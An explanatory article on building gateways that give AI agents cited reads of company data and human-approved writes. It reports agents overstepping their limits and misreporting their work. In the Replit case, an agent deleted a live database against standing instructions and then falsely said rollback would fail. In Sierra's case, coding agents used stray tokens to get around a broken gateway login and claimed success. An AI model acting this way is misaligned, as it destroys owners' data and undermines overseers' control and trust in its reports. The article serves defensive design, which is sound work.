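# Gateways between AI agents and company data: cited answers to reads, human approval of writes

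## What the gateway does and what problem it answers

A gateway between AI agents and company data is a single service through which an organisation's agents read records and request changes to them. An agent here is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out steps by calling tools. A tool call is a request to an outside system to read or change something. The gateway receives each tool call, identifies which agent made it and on whose behalf, checks permission and logs the call.

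Some organisations want the gateway to do more. In the fuller design, it answers questions from a governed data store, where data have named owners, access rules, quality checks and a recorded history of changes. Each answer cites the exact record, version or passage that supports it. The gateway stores each requested change to the data as a proposal, together with its evidence, and the official data stay the same until a person approves it.

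### Two requests about one supplier

In an invented example, a buyer at a manufacturing firm asks the firm's AI purchasing agent how long the firm has to pay supplier S-114. The agent sends a tool call to the gateway. The gateway confirms that the buyer may see supplier records, looks up S-114 in the governed store and returns "30 days" with a citation: supplier record S-114, payment terms, version 12. The buyer can open version 12 to check the answer.

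The buyer then says that S-114 has signed a contract amendment, and asks the agent to change the terms from 30 days to 45. The agent sends a second tool call. With an ordinary database connection, this call would overwrite the 30, but the gateway writes a proposal instead, with the old value, the new value, a link to the amendment and the names of the agent and the buyer. It also records the proposal's base version, which is the version of the data that the agent had read (here, version 12). While the proposal is pending, anyone who asks about S-114 still gets 30 days.

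A reviewer, perhaps the person who owns the supplier data, opens the proposal and reads the amendment. She can accept the change, edit it or reject it. If she accepts, the gateway checks that the record is still at version 12 and then commits the change, which makes it part of the official data. The record moves to version 13, and the next person to ask gets "45 days" with a citation to that version. If the amendment is about a different supplier, she rejects the proposal, and nothing needs to be undone because the change was never committed.

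Many agents send their tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools and data sources. *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* (Sadalage and Chandrasekaran, 2026) ranks what an MCP server can offer by risk: resources are read-only, prompts shape an agent's behaviour, and tools change things. The ranking is rough, since one of the tools in the paper's example only checks whether a payment service is running. Whoever builds a gateway therefore has to mark each tool as reading or writing to determine which calls need a reviewer.

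### The Replit deletion

A gateway takes time and effort, but an agent given only a database login and clear instructions can destroy company data. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, tried something close to this in July 2025. He spent nine days building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. Fortune (2025) reported on 23 July that the agent had deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change.

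According to SaaStr, Replit apps at the time used one database for both development and live data, and the agent could write to it directly. Lemkin hadn't realised that the two shared a database. When some queries returned no results, the agent ran a destructive command against the live records.

It did so despite a standing instruction in the project's replit.md file to make no changes without explicit permission and to always show proposed changes before carrying them out, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*. A gateway enforces nearly the same rule. But Lemkin's version existed only as text for the model to read, and nothing between the agent and the database checked whether anyone had given permission. According to Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025), he later complained that Replit offered no way to enforce a code freeze.

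The agent then made things worse by wrongly telling Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually anyway. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said on 20 July that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget. The case therefore includes a failed read as well as a failed write. If the agent had been required to cite a page for its claim about rollback, Lemkin could have opened the page or seen that there wasn't one.

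Masad publicly confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, and said that Replit was working on staging environments and a planning-only mode in which users could talk to the agent without putting their code at risk. Replit's changelog entry *August 1, 2025* (2025) lists two smaller changes: the agent gained access to Replit's documentation, and a redesigned database pane made development and production easier to tell apart. Replit's current documentation states that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. When a user publishes an update that changes the database's structure, Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test against a migrated copy, and applies the changes only after the user approves.

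Most of the detail in this story comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, so it calls for some caution. The Stack noted that he had not published the full sequence of prompts, and doubted whether "production" was the right word for a quickly built test project. The agent's much-quoted statement that it had "panicked" is generated text and poor evidence about the cause. The underlying models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from mid-2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably. These caveats don't change the basic point, which Masad conceded, that an agent working in development had access to live data and deleted it.

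Replit's remedy suits a coding agent, which can do most of its work on a development database, but not the purchasing agent. Changing S-114's entry to 45 days in a copy of the supplier list doesn't help the people who pay that supplier, so the firm needs a way for an agent's change to reach the official record.

### Three older ideas

The principle that no request may go around the gateway is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted to share computers among users who did not all have clearance for all the data on them. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported a panel's recommendations, with the reference monitor at their centre. This is a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can take the form of a table, with users and programs down the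 side, files and devices along the top, and permitted operations such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must invoke it on every reference, without exception.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The study shows how an existing system could fail these requirements. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check did not apply when the operating system acted for the program, for example to handle input and output. That broke the second requirement. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Company gateways can go wrong in the same two ways. An agent that also holds a database password can skip the check, and a gateway that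 includes a rules engine, dozens of connectors and its own language model is too large to test completely.

Anderson also described something close to the read half of the modern design. A query system could be reasonably secure, even on the hardware of the day, if it checked every reference to the database and users had access only to the query system, with no ability to do general programming. That condition is hard to meet with agents, since general programming is what a coding agent does. The reference monitor also assumes that the system already knows who each user is. Anderson left identification to other measures, and a gateway has to supply it.

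Even a perfect reference monitor would not protect S-114's payment terms from a mistake, because it checks only whether a kind of access is permitted. If the purchasing agent has permission to write to that field, the monitor will allow 450 days as well as 45. Someone who knows the business has to judge whether a permitted change is right.

Finance departments have long dealt with this through the two-person rule. One clerk enters a payment or changes a supplier's bank details, and a different person releases it. Fraud then requires collusion, and an honest mistake has to get past two people. In the gateway, the agent proposes a change and the reviewer releases it, so the agent must not be able to approve its own proposals. The analogy is imperfect because a clerk who enters false figures risks her job, which gives her a reason to be careful that an agent lacks, and because an agent can file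 changes faster than any clerk.

The second person sees the change as a pull request, a form borrowed from software development. A programmer who wants to alter shared code works on a branch, which is an isolated version of the code, and then opens a pull request. This page shows the changed lines against the old ones, the reason for the change and usually the results of automated tests. Colleagues comment and ask for corrections, and once someone with authority approves, the programmer merges the branch into the main version. The proposal for S-114 is a very small pull request, with one changed field, a base version and a signed amendment as its reason.

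### Tool gateways and versioned data stores

Existing systems tend to supply one half of the design. A tool gateway sits between agents and many tools and decides whether to allow each call. Snowflake's *The Enterprise Guide to MCP Gateways* (2026), a vendor's account, describes this decision as whether this agent may make this tool call, with these parameters, for this user, right now. The gateway inserts credentials at the moment of the call, so the agent never holds a password it could leak. Employees choose from a catalogue of approved MCP servers. The gateway inspects prompts and results for personal or confidential data, and it logs both refused and successful calls. Snap and Cloudflare run their own company gateways.

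Demand for such control is growing along with agent traffic. Snowflake cites earnings calls from August 2026 in which Figma reported a 75% rise in MCP write usage in one quarter and Atlassian reported a 400% rise in MCP calls. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how many of the writes were wrong.

In the catalogue in Snowflake's guide, people approve an employee's access to a connector, not each change to a supplier. When the purchasing agent asks for 45 days, a gateway that can only allow or block must either change the terms immediately or refuse. Snowflake also describes hooks, which are pieces of a company's own code that run before and after each call. A builder could use a hook to divert writes into a review queue, but would still need to build the queue, the reviewer's screen and the final commit.

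A versioned data store, by contrast, keeps earlier states of the data and can hold a change apart from the official version. Neon, a database company, provides the branches behind Replit's App History, which saves each version of an app, code and data together, as a checkpoint the developer can return to. GitLake, covered in a later section, is also a versioned data store. Isolation and history make review possible but don't ensure that it happens. Replit already offered rollback in July 2025, and the agent still deleted the live records before anyone had looked at the command.

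Replit's current arrangement partly joins the two halves, since the agent can read production data but not change it, and a person approves structural changes at publication. That approval covers adding or removing a column, but the agent has no way to propose a new value in a single live record. The agent's reads come from a safe copy, which doesn't by itself provide answers that cite their sources.

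The pattern that Sadalage and Chandrasekaran propose comes closer. Their agents never access the underlying data directly. A question about a business quantity goes to a layer of agreed definitions, which generates the database query, and the result comes back with lineage, a record of where the figure came from. Changes go through a short list of declared operations, each with an owner and a set of permissions. At the stage they call "supervised", the agent prepares an action and waits for a person to approve or deny it, and the system logs both the proposal and the decision. They acknowledge that a malicious document cannot authorise a change by itself but can influence what the agent proposes, and a reviewer who sees fabricated evidence, such as a forged amendment in the case of S-114, may let the change through.

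Their article describes a pattern but reports no measurements from a running system that combines cited reads with human-approved writes. Most of the evidence for the design comes from systems that do only one of these, and good results for each would not show how well the two work together.

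## Closing other paths and establishing who is asking

A gateway's builder has to start with one of Anderson's three requirements, that every request pass through the monitor. If a configuration file on the buyer's laptop holds a password for the supplier database, the purchasing agent can use it to set S-114's terms to 45 days without filing a proposal, and the gateway won't log the change. After closing such routes, the builder has to make sure that every call through the gateway includes the names of the person and the agent behind it.

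### Agents use the credentials they find

Sierra, which builds AI agents for other businesses, ran into this while building its own gateway in spring 2026. Its engineers had coding agents write new gateway tools and test them by calling them. According to the *Sierra MCP Gateway Dev Diary*, when the gateway's login was broken, the agents found a working token on the machine and used that instead. When an MCP server didn't quite follow the standard and the normal client failed, the agents wrote web requests by hand and still reported success.

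Sierra's engineers call this cheating. The agents had a task to finish and access to a token, and no attacker or hostile text was involved. This is one company's observation, without counts, from development environments where agents could read files and run commands. Still, it justifies designing on the assumption that any credential an agent can reach is another path to the data, which the agent may well use when the official path fails.

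Telling the agent to stay on the official path is weak protection, as the Replit deletion showed. Checks inside the agent's own program aren't much better. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual paper without experiments, that an agent that can write code can write code that skips the check. Withholding the permission does prevent the action. They add that most company agents in early 2026 could not run arbitrary code. A purchasing agent that has only the gateway's tools is much easier to contain than a coding agent. Sierra's engineers made use of this difference in final tests by switching to consumer assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose narrower abilities kept them to the gateway's official functions.

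### Finding the connections and removing the keys

A company can't close connections it doesn't know about. MoonPay, a payments company that moves money between ordinary currencies and digital assets, used to monitor its employees' AI use through browser controls. Employees then began connecting assistants directly to email, calendars and messaging through MCP, which those controls didn't cover. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *AI Governance in Regulated Industry*, the security team had no reliable inventory of the MCP servers in use and no record of what agents did through them.

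MoonPay bought a control layer from the vendor Speakeasy and focused on seeing how agents were used before enforcing rules. The product can start in a log-only mode, so a security team can learn what employees legitimately use before blocking anything. The deployment has since covered more than 200 MCP servers and 60,000 agent sessions. MoonPay and Speakeasy wrote this account together, and their figures don't include activity that bypasses the gateway.

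An inventory also turns up servers that a company's own teams built. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a production gateway in front of dozens of such servers. Before the gateway existed, some teams had skipped authentication because their servers were "internal only", and others gave all callers the same key. When an employee left, someone had to contact each team to revoke access. For the purchasing agent, the inventory should cover database logins, scheduled jobs and command-line tools as well as MCP servers.

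The next step is to remove standing credentials, meaning passwords, keys and tokens that work until someone revokes them, from the machines where agents run. Most are bearer secrets, which work from anywhere for anyone who has a copy. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens with limited permissions and an expiry date. A separate survey of public GitHub repositories found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid. Public code isn't a sample of company laptops, but the survey suggests checking MCP configuration files first.

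In 2025, malicious versions of the Nx software package stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines. They used the AI command-line tools installed on those machines to help search for the credentials.

If an agent holds no keys, another program has to add them to its requests, as the gateway in Snowflake's guide does. Sierra's *Agency* describes sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, in which agents have no secrets by default. Calls to the language model go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which inserts the real key, and another proxy limits which internet hosts the agent can reach. Snap's *Casper* describes the same approach to source code in Casper, the in-house agent at the company behind Snapchat. The process in which Casper edits code holds no source-control credentials, so every fetch or push goes through a separate controller that authorises each request. Likewise,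 the purchasing agent should hold only a token that the gateway accepts and the supplier database does not.

The gateway itself can hold the database credentials. In Kumar and colleagues' design, it keeps the user's token and gives the agent's software only a session handle, a reference that doesn't work elsewhere. Snap considered keeping tokens in its gateway but chose an existing token service owned by its security team, which already renewed and rotated credentials, so Snap didn't have to build a second system to do that. Keeping tokens outside the gateway also means that someone who breaks into it doesn't automatically get a copy of every stored credential, though they could still send requests through it.

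Making tokens short-lived limits the damage if one leaks. Ganesan proposes also tying each token to a key in the machine's secure hardware, so that a stolen copy is useless on another machine, but nobody has built the full design yet.

All of this depends on finding every key. In case someone missed one, the database itself must let only the gateway's commit account write to the supplier table. Any other account that an agent could use must have read access at most. Cloud platforms offer part of this protection. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes a policy that rejects calls to any MCP tool not marked read-only, across a project or a whole organisation. The policy treats unmarked tools as able to write, so a forgotten label can block a harmless read but can't let a write through. But the policy covers only MCP calls, so the database's own permissions have to block writes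 from scripts that log in directly.

Sierra left some routes open on purpose. Its agents wasted time searching through the hundreds of tools on GitHub's MCP server, and large responses filled their context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. The agents' training had already covered GitHub's command-line tool, which also let them filter results before reading them. Sierra therefore gives the agent a separate, read-only GitHub token limited to specific repositories. It also prefers the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud to a connection through the gateway.

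The GitHub compromise keeps writes on the controlled path, but the gateway neither logs those reads nor adds citations to them. That may be fine for source code, which has its own version history, but it would defeat the gateway's purpose for S-114's payment terms.

### One call at Snap

Once every call goes through the gateway, the gateway has to pass on who made it. One of the first MCP servers Snap tested worked on an engineer's machine but failed behind the central gateway. In the receiving service's logs, the caller appeared as the MCP server's service account instead of the engineer. A service account is a login that belongs to a program. In another test, an agent opened a pull request for an engineer, and GitHub showed the agent's app as the author.

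Snap's *MCP Gateway* explains that services inside the company authenticate only their immediate neighbours. If service A calls B and B calls C, C can verify B but has no information about A. An agent adds another link to the chain, so the services it calls have no information about the person it is acting for.

The remedy is delegated access, in which a credential names both the person who asked and the agent that acts. Kumar and colleagues use an existing OAuth extension for this. The agent exchanges the user's token for a new one that carries both names, and each further agent in a chain adds its own. Snap built an equivalent, the Agent Attestation Token. A request that starts in Slack goes through these steps:

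1. An engineer asks Casper for something that needs an internal tool. Snap's software verifies Slack's signature on the message and looks up who sent it.
2. Casper obtains a token that names the engineer as requester and Casper as the agent. Only a few trusted services can get a token that names someone else as the requester.
3. Casper calls the tool through the gateway, which reads the token and asks Snap's authorisation service about access. For a restricted tool, both the engineer and Casper need permission.
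4. The gateway forwards the call and the token to the MCP server, which passes the token on to the internal service. If the tool belongs to an outside company, the token service adds the engineer's own credentials for that product.
5. The result returns to Casper, and the gateway keeps a record of the call and of the decision to allow or deny it.

Because of the double check, an engineer outside a team can't use that team's restricted tool by asking an agent that has access to it, and an agent can't use a tool merely because the engineer could. In the purchasing example, the buyer may be allowed to edit supplier records, but her agent can still be limited to two tools, one that reads payment terms and one that files a proposal.

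A newly registered agent at Snap starts with read-only permissions. The agent's team and the tool's owner must both approve giving it a destructive tool. As with Snowflake's catalogue, this approval covers only access, so S-114 still needs a reviewer.

Snap's gateway provides access to more than 60 MCP servers with over 1,100 tools. People and Casper made about 1.6 million calls through it in the week ending 11 October 2026, and automated workloads on service accounts make several million more each week. Most calls therefore have no person behind them to check, and only the calling program's own permissions limit what they can do.

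### Cloudflare's label

Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, chose a simpler scheme for an internal portal that now connects 27 MCP servers. Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain in *WriteGuard* that an agent has the permissions of the employee who runs it. If an engineer can't close a ticket, the engineer's agent can't either. Cloudflare decided against separate agent accounts because they would create a second set of permissions to manage and make it less clear which person was responsible.

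The drawback is that other systems can't distinguish Joe from his agents. Roe-Meschke and Johnson imagine that one afternoon, one of Joe's background agents, given too broad a prompt, closes thousands of tickets while Joe closes some by hand. It takes half an hour to find the agent at fault among three sessions. Repairing the damage is then difficult because the ticket system has recorded every change under Joe's name.

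Cloudflare handles this with WriteGuard, a shared layer that runs before the tool. It adds the agent's client and session to the employee's identity. Where a tool writes text, such as a comment on a code change, it also inserts a visible note that an agent wrote it. Cloudflare didn't want to rely on controls in the agent's own software because they vary between products and users can switch them off. The visible note suits comments and emails better than business records. For example, a payment-terms field that holds the number 45 has no room for a note, so the agent's name has to go in the record's history.

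Snap's scheme takes more work to run because people have to register agents, review grants and keep both up to date, and a new agent can do little until they have. In return, an agent that misreads a request or follows an injected instruction can use only the tools its owners gave it, even when it works for an administrator. Cloudflare's scheme has no separate agent permissions to maintain, but an administrator's agent starts out able to do everything the administrator can, so the limits have to come from switches on individual tools, which Cloudflare sets by risk.

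This matters more when the gateway also handles approvals. If the buyer's manager can approve proposals and his agent acts with all his permissions, the agent could approve a change it proposed itself. A label would reveal this afterwards, but a check on the agent's own permissions would prevent it. Cloudflare's scheme could also prevent it if the company disabled the approval tool for all agents. Either way, someone has to decide explicitly that the agent can't approve changes, because the manager's permissions alone don't separate proposing from approving.

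### Scheduled jobs and shared logins

Under Sierra's rule, interactive work runs as the user, while work that is scheduled or shared by a team runs as a service account with only the permissions it needs. If a nightly job ran as its author instead, it would break when that person left or, worse, keep running unnoticed with their broad access.

Older systems may accept only one technical login for everyone. When the buyer's request goes through that login, it reaches the supplier database under the identity of a powerful service account. If the gateway attaches the login without checking the user's permission, anyone who can reach the tool gains all the account's powers. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for someone who has none. In Kumar and colleagues' design, the gateway checks that the person may act through the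 account before it attaches the login, and it logs both identities.

The gateway normally checks only whether someone may use a tool, while the data system controls which records they may see. With a shared login, the data system can't limit records by user, because it applies the service account's rights instead of the user's. If a buyer may see only European suppliers, the gateway has to enforce that limit itself.

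### The access log

WriteGuard's log events contain the server, tool, risk tier, outcome, user, client and duration. Ganesan's design also records the target of the action and the reason for any refusal. For a gateway that cites versions and creates proposals, a useful entry would look roughly like this, with invented values for the request about S-114:

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Time and duration | 14:02:11, 0.2 seconds |
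| Person | the buyer's employee number |
| Agent, client and session | purchasing agent, desktop client, session 381 |
| Server and tool | supplier data, "propose change" |
| Risk tier of the tool | write |
| Target | S-114, payment terms, version 12 |
| Decision and reason | allowed; buyer and agent both have permission |
| Outcome | proposal 2207 created |

The entry for a read would give the version returned, and the reviewer's decision belongs in a separate review record. Refused calls also need entries, because an agent that keeps requesting a tool it doesn't have may be following hostile instructions or may lack a permission it needs.

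Deciding how much content to log is harder. Cloudflare removes values it considers secret, while MoonPay's logs include prompts and results. Full text helps an investigator work out why an agent asked for 45 days, but it also makes the log another copy of confidential data that needs its own access rules.

Cloudflare sends its log events separately from the response, so logging adds no delay, but an event can be lost even when the call succeeds. Cloudflare is still working out what delivery guarantees its customers will require. Losing the log entry for one read may be tolerable, but for a write request, the gateway can save the proposal and its log entry in the same database transaction, so that neither exists without the other. Ganesan also proposes signing each entry with a key the agent can't use and linking it mathematically to the previous entry, so that later deletions can be detected.

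Kumar and colleagues report that during a security review, one query of a single log showed what every agent had done for every user in the previous month. Before the gateway, staff would have had to match incompatible logs from a dozen systems to get this information.

### The price of a single path

Sierra's gateway took about one and a half engineers, sometimes full-time and sometimes alongside other work. It grew from one service to 40 in 13 weeks and now connects 45. Requests for new connections soon came faster than the team could handle, and the team couldn't properly test products it didn't use, so Sierra gave each connection an owner who knew the system. Some monitoring tools needed an extra server process beside the gateway, with copies for each region, and different agents' software handled details of the protocol differently. But Sierra had to set up permissions, auditing and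 legal review only once for the whole company.

Kumar and colleagues had mature OAuth standards to work with, so they found the technology easier than getting every team to route its server through the gateway and give up its own login system. Teams are more likely to agree if joining is quick. One data platform team at Snap created a new MCP server and had it live on the gateway within a week.

Every call also makes an extra hop through the gateway. Kumar and colleagues' gateway stores tokens temporarily so that it doesn't have to query the sign-on system each time. Putting many servers behind one address would also crowd the agent's context with hundreds of tool descriptions, so the gateway includes a search function that keeps the agent's working set of tools small.

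The most serious drawback of a gateway is that every agent relying on it loses access at once when it goes down. Employees with work to finish will then be tempted to give an agent a database password for the afternoon. Sierra's coding agents found their own way around it when only the login was broken. An emergency route should therefore be a login for a named person, on a machine where no agent runs.

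## Answering reads from governed data, with citations

The buyer's question about S-114 reaches the gateway with her name and her agent's attached. The gateway has to find the right value, leave out anything she isn't allowed to see, and return an answer she can check. This is fairly easy for a stored value such as payment terms, but much harder for a computed figure such as quarterly revenue, because an agent can write a query that runs without errors and adds up the wrong data.

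### Looking up a stored fact

The buyer asks how long the firm has to pay S-114. The read takes six steps:

1. The agent turns her sentence into a tool call for one supplier (S-114) and one field (payment terms). If she had typed a company name that fits two suppliers, the gateway would return both and the agent would ask which she meant.
2. The data store applies her permissions. She may see the rows for European suppliers, but not the column with their bank details.
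3. The gateway picks the source. Payment terms are a stored field, so it goes to the supplier record. If she had asked what the firm owes for paying late, no field would hold the answer, and the gateway would search the contracts for a passage.
4. The gateway runs the lookup and gets "30 days" from version 12.
5. It attaches the citation.
6. It returns the answer, or declines and gives a reason, for example that no supplier has this number or that the record failed a quality check.

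Permissions apply before the agent reads any data, because anything it reads can end up in its answer. A walkthrough by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows how to enforce them when a customer asks where an order is and whether it's too late to return some headphones. The agent looks up which tables it may use, reads their columns and writes its own query in SQL, the standard database language. One rule in the data store limits every query to that customer's orders, however the agent words it, and another hides the payment method and billing address. The query tool accepts only read-only SQL, and the database cancels any query that scans more data than a set limit, such as 100 MB.

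The return policy in the same walkthrough comes from a document search, filtered to electronics return policies. Document search is the weaker half of the design. AWS points out that search indexes copy permissions from the source only periodically, so someone who lost access this morning may still find a passage this afternoon. A safer gateway therefore checks permissions at the source document before it returns a passage. The passage may also contain hostile instructions, which a later section covers. The walkthrough's sample answer gives the delivery date and the return policy without citing either, so a builder who copies the design has to add citations.

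### Computing third-quarter revenue

Suppose a European sales manager at the same firm asks for third-quarter revenue. No record contains the answer. An agent that sees only table and column names might write this:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM sales_data
WHERE quarter = 'Q3';
```

The query returns a number, but it adds up the third quarters of every year in the table and may count discounts as income. `sales_data` may also be an old extract that nobody maintains. The firm's fiscal year starts in February, so its third quarter runs from August to October, and the agent can't tell from the column names whether "Q3" follows that calendar.

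The layer of agreed business definitions in Sadalage and Chandrasekaran's pattern, called a semantic layer, supplies what is missing. It generates queries in the same way each time. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, explains why this makes the task easier: the model only has to match the question to an agreed vocabulary, and the layer turns the result into SQL. Here the agent picks the metric "revenue" and the period "fiscal third quarter, 2025", and the layer produces this query, adapted from an example by Sadalage and Chandrasekaran:

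```sql
SELECT SUM(o.order_amount - o.discount_amount) AS revenue
FROM orders AS o
JOIN customers AS c ON c.id = o.customer_id
WHERE o.order_date >= '2025-08-01'
  AND o.order_date <  '2025-11-01'
  AND c.region = 'Europe';
```

The last line comes from the manager's permissions, and it changes the meaning of the answer. If the gateway returns only "€4.2 million", he may well present Europe's revenue as the whole company's, so the answer has to be "€4.2 million, Europe only".

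Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, distinguish two forms of semantic layer: software that compiles the query, as above, and a document of definitions that the model reads before writing its own SQL. The document is quicker to produce, but the model can misapply it. Compiled definitions suit a gateway better because the citation can name an exact definition and the gateway needs no language model. This keeps the gateway closer to Anderson's requirement that people be able to test it completely. But a compiled layer can answer only what someone has defined. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran advise starting with the few metrics that different teams define differently, and keeping every definition in version control with a named owner.

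### A citation that someone can check

"Source: finance database" gives the reader nothing to check. The table shows what the two answers need, with invented values.

| Part | Payment terms | Third-quarter revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | supplier record S-114, field "payment terms" | metric "revenue", definition version 7 |
| Data version | record version 12 | snapshot 8841 of the orders and customers tables |
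| Time read | 3 November 2025, 14:02 | 3 November 2025, 09:14 |
| Query or formula | direct lookup | the full SQL, with its dates and the Europe filter |
| Freshness | read from the official record | last loaded at 02:00; limit 24 hours |

For an answer from a contract, the citation would name the document and its version and quote the passage in full, so that the reader can compare it with the answer.

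A total needs to be cited with its query and data version because no single row supports it. If the €4.2 million is the sum of 18,000 orders, the manager can't tell whether it is right by opening any one of them. He can only check it by running the same query on the same data. The query shows him which orders were counted. He also needs the data version because a late order entered the next day changes the total, and he couldn't otherwise tell whether the original answer was wrong or the data had changed. With both, the gateway can also rerun a sample of old answers every night and flag any that no longer match.

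*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026), a system for answering questions about company data, has the nearest published format. It returns each answer with the SQL, the definitions used, the filters applied and any warnings. It leaves out the data version, which a versioned store can add. AWS's design keeps its tables in Apache Iceberg, which records each state of a table as a snapshot. Routine housekeeping deletes old snapshots, so the firm has to keep them for as long as anyone might need to check an answer. To check an answer, the firm also has to rerun the query with the original permission filter. A finance director who reruns the manager's query with her own broader access would get a different total and might wrongly conclude that the first one was a mistake.

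### Stale prices, data contracts and quarantine

An answer can cite the right field and still give an old value. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran describe a pricing agent whose company has just raised a product's price from $49.99 to $59.99. The agent's copy of the data still has the old price, so it quotes $49.99 and the company loses $10 on each unit sold. A salesperson might have remembered the change, but nothing in the agent's data shows that the price is out of date.

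The paper's remedy is a data contract, a file of rules that software checks automatically. For the price table, the contract requires a price above zero, a currency of dollars, euros or pounds, and a successful load within the last 24 hours. Data that break a rule go into quarantine, where a person reviews them, and agents can read only data that have passed. If asked for a quarantined price, the agent replies that it has no current pricing data. The paper considers combining quality signals into a confidence score but recommends starting with a simpler rule: any breach sends the question to a person, however confident the model is.

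The freshness clock runs from the last successful load, not from the last change to a value. Otherwise S-114's terms would look stale because nobody had changed them for two years. For documents, the clock runs from the last successful rebuild of the search index, because if someone updates a policy but the index still holds the old text, the agent will find and cite the old policy. The authors would also reject any indexed passage that lacks a source, a version, a timestamp or an access scope.

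The 24-hour limit catches a failed load but not a price change between loads. If the copy loads at 02:00 and the price changes at 09:00, a customer who asks at 15:00 gets the old price, because the copy is only 13 hours old and passes the check. An agent that gives binding quotes should read the live price or have an age limit of minutes. The gateway also has to check the age at each read, because data that were fresh when they entered the store can go stale there if the next load fails.

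S-114 raises the same issue. If the gateway reads payment terms from a nightly copy, a buyer who asks an hour after the change to 45 days will still be told 30 days. Reading single records from the official store avoids this. The firm can keep the copy for heavy calculations such as revenue.

### How much a semantic layer helps

Sadalage and Chandrasekaran support their case by citing a rise in accuracy from under 20% to over 92.5%. That figure comes from a benchmark run and announced by AtScale (2024), which sells a semantic layer. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, another vendor. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, tested the product of their employer, dbt Labs. Pillai, an engineer at Cox Automotive, tested a system he had built. The table compares the share of correct answers when the model wrote SQL from the database tables alone with the share when it had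 a semantic layer.

| Test | Questions | Tables only | With semantic layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AtScale | 40, on a standard retail test database | 20% | 92.5% |
| Ganz and Perigaud | 11, each run 20 times, on insurance data | 84.1–90.0% | 98.2–100% |
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev | 100, on retail data | 45.5–50.5% | 67.7–68.7% |
| Pillai | 40, on US vehicle-safety data | 65% | 97–100% |

All four results agree in direction, but AtScale's is now the least useful. BigDATAwire's *AtScale Claims Text-to-SQL Breakthrough with Semantic Layer* (2024) reports that the test used Gemini Pro 1.5 and that, with the semantic layer, the model also sent its queries to AtScale's own engine instead of the database. Models have since become much better at writing SQL without help. On the original insurance tables, Ganz and Perigaud found that GPT-4 answered 32.7% of questions correctly in 2023, while two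 models from early 2026 each answered 64.5% correctly.

Their dbt figures also depend on preparation for the test questions. At first the semantic layer reached only 72.7%, because it couldn't answer three of the 11 questions. The testers then had a language model build three new tables to cover exactly those questions. These also helped plain SQL, which is why it scores so well in the table above. A firm can't add a definition for every question in advance.

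Still, the best argument for the layer is probably how it failed. When it couldn't answer, it returned an error message, while the model writing its own SQL returned a plausible wrong number. Ganz and Perigaud overstate this when they claim that the layer never silently returns wrong data. The compiled query is right only if the model has picked the right metric, and "sales" could mean orders placed or money received.

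Rumiantsau and Fokeev gave three models a 4 KB document of definitions, and each model's accuracy rose by 17 to 23 percentage points. Almost a third of the answers were still wrong.

Pillai combined business definitions with checks on each query before it runs. The checks cover the formula, joins, filters and the user's row permissions, and the model gets up to three attempts to fix a rejected query. In his main test, on synthetic data, a model with definitions but no checks ignored the row permissions on 35% of questions, while the full system never did. But he hadn't told the model without checks what the permissions were, so the test shows that definitions don't enforce access rules, not that models disobey them. His count of zero violations also relies on the same checks the system uses to correct itself. Enforcing row permissions in the data store, as AWS does, avoids the problem.

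Getting the model to decline a question proved harder. Pillai wrote 40 difficult questions, many about plausible metrics that nobody had defined, such as an "injury rate". Claude Opus 4.8 refused or asked for clarification in 86% of the cases where it should have. When asked about year-over-year change, it invented a growth formula in all three runs. A gateway that compiles its queries can return an error for any metric missing from its list, but people also need answers to questions that nobody foresaw. Ganz and Perigaud suggest using the semantic layer for official figures and free-form SQL for exploration. A gateway that allows both should label answers from free-form SQL as not based on an approved definition.

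Pillai's full system used five times as many tokens as plain SQL generation, and took 7.8 seconds per question instead of 6.1.

### Agents on company databases

Tests not meant to promote a product give lower and more varied results, though the three main ones all have company authors. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,066 questions from the logs of real company users, on subjects such as finance and human resources, with correct SQL written by experts. The best system got 6.8% right when given only the question and the table structure. Its score rose to 15.9% when it was also given the relevant business document, and to 21.4% when it was given only the passages experts had picked instead of the whole document.

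On a sample of 212 questions, human experts given those passages scored 84.0%, so the questions were mostly answerable. With the full documents, they scored only 46.2%. Much of the difficulty is evidently in finding the right rule in a long document, which is a reason to turn such rules into definitions beforehand. The models date from spring 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

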